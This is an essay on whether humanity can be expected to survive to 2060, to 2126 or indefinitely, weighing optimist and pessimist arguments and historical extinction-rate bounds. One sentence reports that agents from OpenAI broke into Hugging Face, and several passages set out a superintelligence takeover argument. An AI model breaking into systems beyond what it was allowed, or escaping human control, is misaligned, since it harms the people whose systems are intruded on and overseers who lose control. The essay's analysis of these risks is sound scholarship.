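# Grounds for expecting a human future beyond the current generation

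## What is being claimed, and what an argument for it needs

Philosophers, forecasters and a small field of existential risk researchers study the long-term future of humanity, which was traditionally a subject for theology. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of what it could have become. The subject matters in practice because governments already act on beliefs about it. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists climate change, nuclear waste disposal, population policy and research funding among the areas where arguments often rest on unstated assumptions about the human future, the most basic of which is that there will be one.

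A person needs no evidence to hope that humanity will outlast everyone now alive, but needs grounds to expect it in a way that ought to persuade someone else. How strong those grounds must be depends on the claim, and "humanity has a future" can mean at least three things.

### Three claims with different dates

The weakest claim is that people born after today will be alive in 2060. It would be false only if a catastrophe killed everyone, or at least everyone under about thirty-four, or if births stopped almost at once. A stronger claim is that humanity will still exist in 2126, when today's newborns would be a hundred and nearly everyone now alive will be dead. The strongest is that humanity will continue indefinitely.

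"Indefinitely" cannot mean forever. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) points out that humanity will go extinct at some point, if only because the universe will run down, so only early extinction should count as a catastrophe. That still leaves the question of how late is late enough. Bostrom uses a horizon of a hundred thousand years in discussing extinction. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), told the interviewer Andy Fitch that the lifespan of a typical species would give humanity about a million years, and that some species have lasted for hundreds of millions. A useful version of the claim is that no catastrophe will end human history before timescales like these have passed.

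In practice each of the larger claims includes the smaller ones, so it cannot be more probable than they are. The gap is wide because the risk of extinction accumulates over time. If, for illustration, that risk were a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of extinction would be about 3% by 2060, 10% by 2126, and 63% within a thousand years. The same annual risk that barely lowers the probability of surviving to 2060 would push the probability of surviving indefinitely toward zero.

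Someone defending the 2060 claim has to show that danger stays fairly low for three and a half decades, and can mostly consider weapons, governments and technologies that already exist or are in view. An argument for the 2126 claim has to account for a century of inventions that nobody has made yet. The indefinite claim requires risk to fall to a very low level and stay there, which Ord calls existential security.

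### A future, and a human future

Extinction defeats all three claims if it comes early enough. Researchers also worry about outcomes that leave people alive.

One is unrecovered collapse, in which civilisation breaks down worldwide and never rebuilds. Ord's example, in the conversation with Fitch, is a ruined environment that leaves humanity foraging forever. Bostrom thinks this unlikely. Every past collapse has been local, with other societies carrying on, and groups who quarantined themselves in time could survive even a disease that killed everyone it infected. He finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people survive but can never recover from. That is weak evidence, since it depends on what one person can imagine, and Greaves still lists the case where a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns.

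In permanent stagnation, society survives but can never develop beyond some limit. Life might be comfortable, or it might be what Ord calls a world in chains, where a totalitarian regime gains global power and nobody can escape it. Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose their influence over the future, whether or not they die. Ord compares this to the situation of chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on what humans do.

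People could be living in 2126 under any of these last three conditions, so a forecast only that people will be alive then would come true in all of them, even though many researchers would say that the worst had happened. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. On that definition, an existential catastrophe can leave billions of people alive. Human beings could also disappear without one, provided that intelligent successors took over and did well.

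Bostrom's later sorting of the possible futures into four families makes the same gap visible from another side.

- Extinction covers two events. The species may simply die out, or it may change into something different enough that it no longer counts as *Homo sapiens*.
- In recurrent collapse, civilisation falls and rises again without end. The cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation and yet too weak ever to finish off the species. Bostrom doubts that such a balance could last.
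- On a plateau, technology levels off near the present level or somewhat above it. Stopping right where we are would break several long trends at a time of unusually fast change, and stopping a little later needs an explanation of what does the stopping.
- Posthumanity is a radical change in the human condition. A population above a trillion would be enough to qualify, and so would a life expectancy above 500 years.

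His conclusion then rests mainly on an argument about time. If each cycle of collapse has some chance of ending in extinction or in a breakthrough, and that chance does not shrink towards zero too fast, the cycle eventually ends. A plateau could last longer, because a very stable political system with strong surveillance might hold it in place, but it too becomes less likely over longer periods. That leaves mostly extinction and posthumanity over the very long run. Anyone who accepts this and still argues for an indefinite human future is arguing mostly for some kind of posthuman future, and has to say whether it includes human beings.

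A posthuman civilisation may or may not include humans. A trillion people like those alive today would be posthuman in Bostrom's sense but human in the ordinary one. A civilisation of uploads, which are minds copied from brains into computers, would also be posthuman, and might contain no living bodies. The philosopher Émile Torres, writing in Salon (2023), distinguishes two ways of losing the species. In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. Final extinction adds the condition that no successors take its place. If uploads remained after all the people were gone, the extinction would be terminal but not final.

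Philosophers disagree about how much that would matter. Bostrom and Ord use "humanity" broadly enough to include successors of other kinds. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, argues for a narrower meaning that combines human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On her account, a world where machines carry on science and art after the last person has died is no better than extinction. She would also say that humanity had ended if one man and one woman survived, just able to feed themselves and have children but with no prospect of rebuilding the population. We can leave the question of value open for now, but the factual claim must keep to one meaning, because evidence that intelligence will persist on Earth doesn't by itself show that people will.

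### Kinds of risk

Per-century risk is the probability that an existential catastrophe happens in a given century, if none has happened before then. If it were 10% for both this century and the next, the chance of getting through both without one would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

Natural risk comes from sources such as asteroids, and human-made risk from things people create, such as nuclear weapons. According to Ord, human-made risk overtook natural risk when the atomic bomb was developed.

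Risks also differ in how they depend on time. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, explains that a state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. If no one tries to deflect it, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a "step" risk, comes from passing into a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the passage takes. The usual example is the first creation of superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Much of that danger depends on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend.

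According to the same entry, most existential risk lies in transitions, because natural risks tend to be state risks, while human-made risks tend to be transition risks and are much larger. This inference is loose, since some human-made risks are state risks. Nuclear arsenals, for example, are dangerous for as long as they exist.

The distinction changes what delay can achieve. If nobody builds a superintelligence before 2060, that transition cannot defeat the 2060 claim, but it could still defeat the indefinite one. Delay helps a long-dated claim only if people use the time to make the transition safer, or if they never go through it. Meanwhile, every state risk keeps accumulating.

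### Six tests for an argument

Writers on existential risk set various requirements for an argument about humanity's future, usually one at a time and for different purposes. The six tests below combine these requirements, and no single author proposed the whole list.

1. The argument makes a dated claim about a named population. Bostrom's 2009 survey shows what happens otherwise. It reports that the philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30% chance of failing to survive the next five centuries, that the astronomer Martin Rees put the odds of surviving the twenty-first century at no better than even, and that Bostrom himself thought it misguided to go below 25% for existential disaster, with no time limit. Nobody can average those figures, since they have three different horizons and do not all concern the same outcome. The population matters as much as the date. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal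 Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs the creation of superintelligence from the standpoint of people who already exist, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. That may or may not be right for them. It gives no reason to expect that anybody will come after them.

2. It gives a starting level of risk, with evidence. The level needs a date of its own, because it moves: Ord (2024), in *The Precipice revisited*, judged that the risk from climate change was falling while the risk of nuclear war had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The evidence is bound to be indirect. Ord told Fitch that pinning down a one per cent chance by experiment might take a thousand trials, and nobody can run humanity a thousand times, so the estimate has to rest on the best available evidence and some inductive reasoning. Selection is a problem too. Bostrom grants that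 scholars who think the threats severe may be the likeliest to write books about them.

3. It gives a reason why risk falls and then stays low. A *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward* states the difficulty simply: if the risk is high, the future of humanity is likely to be short. Surviving one dangerous century does little for the indefinite claim if the next is just as dangerous. Bostrom offers three lines of thought on which this period might be a critical phase. A civilisation guided by superintelligent planning might avoid later disasters; self-sustaining colonies in space might spread the risk; or the dangerous technologies might all arrive within a few centuries, so that any that were going to destroy humanity would already have done so. He presents these as things one might believe. An argument that relies on one of them has to establish it.

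4. It includes a transition account, a step-by-step description of how the world gets from the present danger to the safer condition, naming the actors and why they would act. Bostrom asked in 2002 for a better understanding of the passage from human to posthuman society, and above all of where it could go terminally wrong. In 2009 he applied a similar demand to the idea that humanity might simply stop developing technology. Where would enough unwillingness come from to overcome the present momentum? How would the decision bind every country and every underground movement? What would keep later generations from reversing it, over tens of thousands of years? And could all this happen without tools, such as mind control or total surveillance, that would themselves transform the human condition? Proposals for a safer path can face the same questions. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*,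 a forum summary of his views, has a small example of an answer: the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because gradual progress would let them see the danger in systems that already exist. That supplies two actors and a motive. A full account would go on to how each side checks on the other and what happens if one cheats.

5. It states a probability. "Likely" might mean 55% or 95%, and a reader cannot set it against a starting level of risk. Bostrom suggests elsewhere that market betting odds can stand in for the best current estimate of a probability, then notes why they fail here: only a fool would bet on human extinction, since there would be no chance of collecting. The number has to come from the steps of the argument itself.

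6. It names observations that would count against it. Ordinary forecasts improve because forecasters see their mistakes, and extinction leaves no forecasters. The argument therefore has to point to earlier signs, such as growing arsenals, broken treaties or safety methods that fail on weaker systems. Permanence is hard to observe as well. Greaves remarks that someone living just after a global totalitarian takeover could not know for certain that it would last. The same holds for safety: a calm century is compatible with a lasting fall in risk and also with luck.

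The indefinite claim needs all six of these, but the 2060 claim can do without some. If good evidence put the chance of the 2060 claim failing at 3%, its defender could give it 97% without explaining why risk should fall later on. The defender would need a transition account only if a dangerous transition, such as the first superintelligence, might well come before 2060. It is harder to leave out that account for 2126, because an argument covering a whole century has to show either that no such transition will happen in it or that people will survive one.

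## Separating grounds from general optimism

The best-known optimists about the future mostly argue that life will keep getting better, because it has done so for two centuries and because people are good at solving problems. This general optimism addresses a different question from the three dated claims. It may be right about progress and still leave open whether anyone will be alive in 2126.

### Five versions of the case

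In *The Future of Progress*, a chapter of *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker presents the most data. Since the late eighteenth century, life expectancy worldwide has risen from 30 to 71, and extreme poverty has fallen from almost 90% of humanity to less than 10%. So that nobody mistakes this progress for utopia, he adds that seven hundred million people still live in extreme poverty and nine countries hold more than 10,000 nuclear weapons. He grants that past improvement need not continue, but thinks it probably will for many of the trends he graphs. He argues that the gains have accumulated and support one another, since a richer world can pay for better health care and a better-educated one starts fewer wars. To people who think the best days are over, he repeats the historian Thomas Macaulay's question from 1830, which asks on what principle we should expect only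 deterioration ahead when we see only improvement behind us.

The economist Julian Simon offered trends and also a mechanism, which he described in a 1995 essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In his account, more people and higher incomes cause shortages and pollution. Shortages push up prices, pollution causes protest, and both give people a reason to look for solutions. Most attempts fail, but in a free society someone eventually succeeds, and the new source or substitute leaves people better off than if the problem had never come up. Simon expected progress to continue indefinitely, past 2100. In 1996, in *Resources and Population*, he made a standing offer to bet a week's or a month's pay that any trend in material welfare would improve, with his opponent choosing the trend, country and year.

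*Does Doom Loom?*, Simon's article for the magazine *Reason*, adds an evolutionary argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Societies whose customs used up their resources tended to disappear, so the customs people have inherited should favour survival. Simon limits this argument to conditions not too different from those of the past. He also admits that long trends sometimes reverse, citing the number of horses in the United States.

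In *The Principle of Optimism*, the physicist David Deutsch argues from a principle instead. He holds that all evils come from insufficient knowledge and that no law of nature prevents progress. In his view, when people try to improve something and fail, it is always because they "did not know enough, in time". He describes this primarily as a way of explaining failure, not as a prophecy of success.

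In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) turns a similar belief into a programme. He claims that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology creates. He cites the Green Revolution as a response to starvation and vaccines as a response to pandemics. He thinks the human population could reach 50 billion and then grow far beyond that on other planets.

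In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, applies the optimistic view to superintelligence, which he thinks is close. He writes that progress looks vertical when we look ahead and flat when we look back, but "it's one smooth curve". He thinks people can adapt to almost anything, and he expects that in the 2030s they will still love their families and swim in lakes, though much else may be wildly different.

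These five opinions are not independent, so their agreement should count for less than it first appears to. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of Steven Pinker’s Enlightenment Now*, points out that Pinker opens his book with one of Deutsch's maxims and draws on him throughout. Andreessen quotes both Deutsch and Simon and lists them among his "patron saints".

### How the five do on the six tests

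None of these authors set out to pass the tests, and an author whose case fails them may still be right about progress. The results show how much a reader would have to add to each case before using it as an argument for survival.

| Test | Pinker | Simon | Deutsch | Andreessen | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated claim, named population | No | Yes, about welfare | No | No | In part |
| Starting level of risk | No | No | No | No | No |
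| Reason risk falls and stays low | In part | For shortages | Only that it could | Asserted | Asserted |
| Transition account | In part | For shortages | No | No | An outline |
| Probability | No | No | No | No | No |
| Observations that would count against it | In part | Yes, about welfare | No | No | No |

Simon gives the best grounds, though on a narrower subject, the welfare of people who are still around to be measured. His bet had a set date and an outcome that would cost him money. He also explains who would act and why, since people look for new copper when copper gets expensive. In his Cato Institute essay, he concedes that irrational war or some new pollution "may finish us off", but doesn't estimate how likely that is. In *Does Doom Loom?*, he mentions nuclear destruction as one way civilisation might collapse, then moves on to pollution and the sharing of resources between generations.

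Pinker gives no starting level of risk because he doubts that anyone can. In an essay adapted from the same book, he agrees with Ord that nobody can rerun history, but concludes that a probability of 0.01 or 0.001 mostly reflects how confident the assessor feels. He also doesn't think past wars and attacks help much, because the most extreme events are too few and too scattered to fit a reliable curve. In his view, we know only that very bad things can happen. This is a fair objection to precise estimates of doom, but it applies equally to confidence in survival, because people who can't tell a risk of 1% from a risk of 0.001% have no grounds for assuming the lower one.

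He offers more on the transition account. For nuclear weapons he lists stronger international institutions, taking forces off high alert and verified reductions of the arsenals, but he doesn't explain who would adopt these measures or why rivals would agree. Readers can at least check the trends he offers as observations. In 2018 he called war between countries obsolescent, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four years later counts against that claim.

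In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, Deutsch separates his principle from his expectation that progress will continue, which he gives as a further opinion. When Horgan asked what worried him most, Deutsch said that people with evil ideologies might have weapons of mass destruction. He complained that there was no plan for protecting anyone against this, so by his own telling nobody has a transition account for that danger.

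Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the ideas that he says have demoralised society, so he never estimates it. But one of his arguments does bear on survival. He thinks that societies that stop growing turn to internal fighting and then collapse. If so, stopping technology is dangerous too, and anyone who recommends it has to compare the two risks. Andreessen doesn't make this comparison, because he doesn't estimate the size of either risk.

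Altman comes closest to describing a path through the AI transition. He proposes first solving the alignment problem and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. This gives an order of events and a standard for success, but he doesn't say who will solve alignment, how they will do it, or what will stop companies from selling the technology before then. "If history is any guide", he writes, people will find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. That history is relevant to jobs but is little evidence about controlling machines more capable than their makers, which no earlier generation had to do.

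The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complains that Altman is trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine when the default is clearly that it won't be. Mowshowitz's claim about the default also needs an argument. Still, Altman ends with a wish that humanity will pass "uneventfully" through superintelligence, and he does not say which events would change his mind. In July 2026, agents from his company broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, Fortune (2026) reported that Altman was thinking, for the first time in over a decade, about what comes after superintelligent AI.

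### Why rising averages do not limit the chance of ruin

Suppose, for illustration, that every year carries a 0.2% chance of ruin, meaning a catastrophe that ends humanity, and that life gets a little better in every year without one. The chance of eighty unbroken years of progress is then 0.998^80, or about 85%, and the chance of ruin within a century is about 18%. Someone living in the eightieth year would have data showing eighty years of steady improvement, but would still face the same 18% chance of ruin over the next hundred years.

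Eighty good years would look the same on a graph whether the yearly risk of catastrophe was about 0.2% or zero. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should, after seeing those years, lower the probability of the 0.2% risk only from 50% to about 46%. If the yearly risk were 5%, eighty calm years would have less than a 2% chance of happening. A long run of progress is therefore good evidence against extreme danger but poor evidence against moderate danger. Selection effects, which the next section discusses, may make it weaker still.

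Life expectancy is an example of an average that leaves out the risk. Statisticians usually calculate it by taking this year's death rates at each age and working out how long a newborn would live if those rates never changed. A catastrophe that has not happened adds nothing to this year's death rates, so Pinker's figure of 71 would be the same whether the yearly chance of ruin were zero or 0.2%. If the 0.2% risk were included, a child who would otherwise live exactly 71 years could expect to live about 66.

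A life expectancy of sixty-six is still more than twice the eighteenth-century figure. A person can accept all of Pinker's graphs and be very glad to have been born recently, yet still expect few generations to follow. If the risk of extinction is 0.2% a year, humanity's chance of lasting another thousand years is below 14%.

One answer to Macaulay is that the knowledge behind past improvement has also produced new ways to end it, as nuclear physics gave people both power stations and bombs. How strong a reason this is to expect a break in the trend depends on the particular danger. Some trends do count directly. Nuclear arsenals have shrunk by 85%, according to Pinker, and that bears on the risk of nuclear war in a way that literacy and road deaths do not. Even there, someone has to show how much the reduction lowers the chance of ruin, given the weapons that remain.

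### What the failed predictions of doom are worth

Optimists reply that similar warnings have been wrong before, and their favourite example is the biologist Paul Ehrlich. Econlib, an economics website, quotes his 1968 forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and 1980s whatever anyone did, and his 1974 forecast of a "genuine age of scarcity" before 1985. Neither came true. In 1980 Simon bet him that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would fall over ten years, and Simon won. The Independent Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Simon, draws the wider lesson that people will probably keep getting richer, because society now has a system for harnessing ingenuity.

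Pinker also cites the Y2K bug. In the 1990s, computer scientists warned that software that stored only the last two digits of a year would fail on 1 January 2000, and the world spent about $100 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong, and the people who had done the repairs took the credit. But many countries and small businesses that had made no preparations had no trouble either, which makes Y2K an unusually clear case of a false alarm.

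These failed predictions suggest that experts overstate dangers, especially dangers that fit a story they already believe, which is a reason to discount the next warning. They are weaker evidence about the danger itself.

The famine Ehrlich predicted would have left survivors to record that he was right, so we can learn something from its absence. But extinction would leave no one to record a correct prediction, so we would see only failed ones even if the risk had been large.

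According to an account of the wager on the blog A Medley of Potpourri (2018), Ehrlich lost on metals he had picked himself, and the price of each fell for different reasons. Manufacturers replaced tin with aluminium, for example, and better mining methods led to huge finds of nickel. Simon's mechanism worked because buyers felt the shortage early, in the price, and had years to respond. An engineered pandemic or a war may give no such signal, and may leave no time to look for a substitute after it starts.

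Some predictions fail because people act on them. When asked whether doom warnings might have helped improve the environment, Simon agreed that people who warn of real trouble help, but said he knew of no evidence that false warnings do any good on balance. Pinker counts the ozone hole among the global challenges the world has dealt with. A forecaster who had predicted disaster from it if nothing changed would have been right.

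Finally, some risk remains even if each warning is heavily discounted. If there were twenty independent warnings and each had only a 1% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be about 18%. Pinker would object that people can lengthen such a list at will, and that the more disasters they imagine, the more likely disaster seems to them. He is right that imagining a danger does not make it more likely, so the dangers need to be examined one at a time.

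### Knowledge as a defence

The stronger reply is that knowledge produces defences as well as threats. Pinker quotes Deutsch's example of people who died of cold on top of the materials for a fire because they did not know how to light one. Similarly, Pinker says, earlier people could do nothing about asteroids, whereas we can track them and nudge them off course. He also mentions a NASA scheme to cool a supervolcano by pumping water through it, and says we might grow food under artificial light if the sky went dark. He concludes that technology has made this era uniquely safe from these natural threats.

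This is a good argument for natural risk, because it identifies dangers and what people could do about them. It works less well for human-made risk, because the same growth of knowledge creates the danger. Even if every problem has a solution, people may not find it "in time," as Deutsch puts it, before the problem kills them. Starvation and infectious disease did enormous harm for thousands of years before anyone invented the remedies on Andreessen's list, but neither killed everyone, so people still had time to invent those remedies.

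*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton‐Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) assesses defences in three layers: preventing a catastrophe from starting, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough that some people survive a global one. Extinction is most likely where all three layers are weak. If each layer independently stopped 90% of the threats that reached it, one in a thousand would get through, compared with one in eight if each stopped half. Deflecting asteroids strengthens prevention and growing food under lights strengthens resilience, but neither protects against a hostile superintelligence. An optimist who expects knowledge to protect humanity therefore has to say which layer it will strengthen, against which danger, and by when.

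### Hoping, expecting and choosing to be optimistic

Much of the confusion comes from using "optimism" for different things, including hope and expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard account of hope, which is wanting an outcome and believing it is possible. Expecting an outcome means thinking it likely, whether or not one wants it. A patient can reasonably hope that a treatment with a one-in-fifty chance of success will work, but would be foolish to expect it to.

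Some philosophers find the standard account of hope incomplete, because two people can want the same thing and give it the same small chance while one hopes and the other despairs. Some propose that a hopeful person must also see a way the outcome could really come about. On that view, a transition account is useful even if it doesn't establish how likely the outcome is, because it can turn a mere wish into hope. Turning that hope into expectation still requires showing that events will probably follow that path.

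The third kind is optimism that people adopt because it helps them act. "Existential hope" has become a name for it, but *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) originally defined the phrase as the chance of something extremely good happening, the counterpart of existential risk. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that has promoted emerging technologies since 1986, now runs a project called Existential Hope. The project's *What if the future could actually be good?* defines the term as the belief that people can build a future where humanity flourishes, and adds that great outcomes are possible if they act but not guaranteed. The 2015 definition is a probability, while Foresight's is closer to an attitude that someone could hold at almost any level of risk.

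The motivation to work for a good future depends on how much the work would improve the chances of one, but whether to expect that future depends on its overall probability. Suppose there is a 40% chance that people do the necessary work, a 70% chance that things go well if they do, and a 20% chance if they don't. The work raises the chance of success by fifty percentage points, which is an excellent reason to do it, but the overall chance that things go well is still only 40%.

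Fatalism may have real effects. Pinker cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most of the respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the grim outlook meant they had to focus on looking after themselves and those they loved. The survey does not show which belief caused the other, but it is reason enough to worry about fatalism. People who study extinction worry about it too. In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*, Torres warns against a pessimism that makes people accept destruction as inevitable, and endorses what the economist Paul Romer calls conditional optimism, roughly the view that things can go well if people do the work.

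None of this makes a useful belief true. Andreessen quotes Deutsch as saying that we have a duty to be optimistic, because the future is open and we are all responsible for it. Even if we can have a duty to work for a good future, we can hardly have a duty to think it 90% likely. If optimism does make people safer, it belongs in the argument as one cause among others, with evidence of how much it helps.

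### The same standard for pessimists

Average living conditions do not determine the chance of ruin, whether they are getting better or worse. Poverty could rise for fifty years without anything threatening the species. Someone who concludes from wars, wildfires and political decay that humanity is finished has left out the same steps as the optimists. Ehrlich, by contrast, gave dates and numbers, so we can say that he was wrong.

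A more pessimistic estimate of risk is not necessarily a stronger reason to reduce it. Vanderbilt University, in an account of Thorstad's paper, reports that in his models greater pessimism lowers the value of reducing the risk, because high risk makes for a short future.

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they are more optimistic than most people about nuclear power, biotechnology and many other technologies, and less worried about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. General pessimism therefore doesn't explain their concern about superintelligence.

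Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the common compromise of settling on a middling probability after hearing many hopeful and many frightening stories about AI. They ask us to imagine someone who claims that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Authors could fill one book with stories in which this happens and another with stories in which it doesn't, but nobody should conclude that the odds are even. The outcome is very specific, and it won't come about unless something powerful is steering towards it.

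This is correct about stories, and it counts against much optimistic writing as well as the frightening kind. Their own argument has to meet the same standard. They argue that researchers are trying to build AI far smarter than any human and will probably succeed at some point, that current methods give people very little control over what such a system steers towards, and that most of the directions it could take are bad for us. Counting the bad directions is not enough to show that the outcome will be bad, because training might reliably pick one of the few good ones. AI companies are trying to produce systems that do what people want, whereas nobody is trying to produce eight purple whales. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that these companies have very little control over what their systems steer towards.

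Pinker disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares on the same point. He thinks that fear of AI confuses intelligence with a drive to dominate, and that it depends on engineers being clever enough to build an all-powerful machine yet foolish enough to give it control without testing it. He also finds it odd that such an intelligent machine would cause havoc by misunderstanding its instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on a misunderstanding, because they think the machine simply wouldn't care about us. The two sides disagree about testing, specifically whether engineers can find out what a system is aiming at, and correct it, before it is too powerful to correct. Evidence, unlike someone's temperament, can help answer that question.

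People can agree on precautions without agreeing on how likely catastrophe is. Yudkowsky and Soares write that even a fifty-fifty guess about whether superintelligence would kill us would more than justify an aggressive international response. Pinker (2018), in *Enlightenment now*, says that preventive action would be prudent in a world that might face a 5% chance of catastrophe, just as people buy fire extinguishers and insurance. People who buy these still expect their houses to be standing next year. Someone can therefore support strong precautions and still expect humanity to survive, and we can't infer from their support what probability they have in mind.

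## Reading the record of past survival

*Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, and perhaps more than 300,000. This is the longest record of human survival available, and it puts a firm limit on the risk from one kind of danger. For other kinds, the useful record is much shorter or doesn't exist. It is also unclear whether survivors can learn anything from having survived, since nobody could have observed human extinction.

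### What 200,000 years rule out

Ord summarizes the argument in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Our species has been around for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 1% in each of them, the chance of surviving them all would have been 0.99^2000, or about 1 in 540 million. So the risk from natural causes must have been much lower than 1% a century, provided that it hasn't been rising. Unlike a list of known hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes, this reasoning also covers natural dangers that nobody has discovered yet.

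*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) gives the full calculation. It assumes that a species faces the same small risk of extinction, r, every year, so its chance of lasting t years is e^(−rt). It then compares how well different values of r fit the fact that we are still here.

Multiplying an extinction rate of 0.000069 a year, or roughly 1 in 14,000, by a survival time of 200,000 years gives 13.8. A species facing that rate would have had a chance of e^(−13.8), or about one in a million, of lasting as long as we have. At a comparison rate of 1 in 100 million a year, the chance would have been 99.8%. Our survival is therefore about a million times more likely under the lower rate than under 1 in 14,000. At a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, the same calculation gives e^(−2.3), or a 10% chance of survival.

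The answer also depends on the date chosen for the origin of our species. The oldest fossils of modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, while fossils found more recently in Morocco, which have some primitive features, are about 315,000 years old.

| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly rate at which survival was 10% likely | Yearly rate at which survival was one in a million |
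|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These percentages give the chance of surviving so long if the rate were that high, not the chance that the rate is that high. Someone who had strong reasons to believe in a high rate could still believe in one after seeing this record. The one-in-a-million column also depends on the model being right, and the chance that the model is wrong somewhere is surely greater than one in a million. I would not rely on the bottom row either. A genus survives as long as any one of its species does, so two million years of *Homo* is weaker evidence about a single species than it looks. The 1 in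 87,000 bound is the safest one to use.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues check their bounds against other evidence. The highest extinction rate they cite for mammals in the fossil record is about one extinction per species every 560,000 years. Among hominins, the group that contains humans and their extinct relatives, *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median hominin species lasted about 970,000 years after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. These figures all imply extinction rates below the annual bound of 1 in 87,000.

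The frequency of past natural disasters is also evidence about extinction risk. Asteroids at least five kilometres across arrive about once in six million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million. Supervolcanoes are the difficult case, because one recent estimate puts eruptions of more than a thousand cubic kilometres at one every 17,000 years. If each of those could wipe out humanity, the estimated upper limit on extinction risk would be too low. But the worst eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived both before and after it. Most species of great ape also show no sign of a population crash at that time.

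For the two nearer claims, this is nearly enough reassurance about natural risk. At 1 in 87,000 a year, natural causes would have about a 0.04% chance of ending humanity by 2060 and a 0.1% chance by 2126. The record supports the indefinite claim much less. At the same rate, humanity's chance of lasting another million years would be about 1 in 100,000, and even at 1 in 870,000 a year it would be only about 32%. The true risk may be far below either upper bound, but humanity hasn't survived long enough for its own record to show that.

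### Why the bound stops at human-made risk

The calculation assumes that the danger has stayed the same or fallen. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 of the 200,000 years, or 0.04% of the record, and the earlier years provide no evidence about the danger they pose.

If the human-made risk of extinction had been zero until 1945 and 1% a year since, humanity would have had a 44% chance of reaching 2026. Our survival is therefore only weak evidence against that hypothesis. The earlier millennia add no further evidence against it, because it assumes there was no human-made risk in those years.

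Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to show how easily a modern danger could exceed their bound. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the lower of those odds would still mean a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction that year, more than four times their loosest bound. Kennedy's odds were one man's impression and the one-in-a-thousand share is an assumption, so the calculation doesn't measure the risk, but it does show that modest-looking assumptions about human-made danger can lead to extinction rates too high for any natural species to have survived for long.

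Some dangers have both natural and human causes. A disease can start naturally and then spread through air travel, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The bound still helps a little with such cases. Someone who thinks natural disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year has to argue that modern conditions have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 under the tightest bound. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that travel and other changes may have increased the danger from natural pandemics, while antibiotics, quarantine, the germ theory of disease and our spread across the world have reduced it. He thinks the risk is still in the same general range, but says it is hard to be sure how these changes balance out.

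### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

For nuclear war, we have to use the short record. The standard tool is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the estimated chance that it happens in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If each of the 81 years since then counts as a trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/83 chance of such use per year, or about 1.2%.

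The extra 1 and 2 come from assuming, before the first trial, that every chance between 0 and 100% is equally likely. The estimate then starts at one half and falls with each year without nuclear war, so we can't simply compound 1.2%. The rule gives a 34/116 chance of nuclear war by 2060, or about 29%, and a 100/182 chance by 2126, or about 55%.

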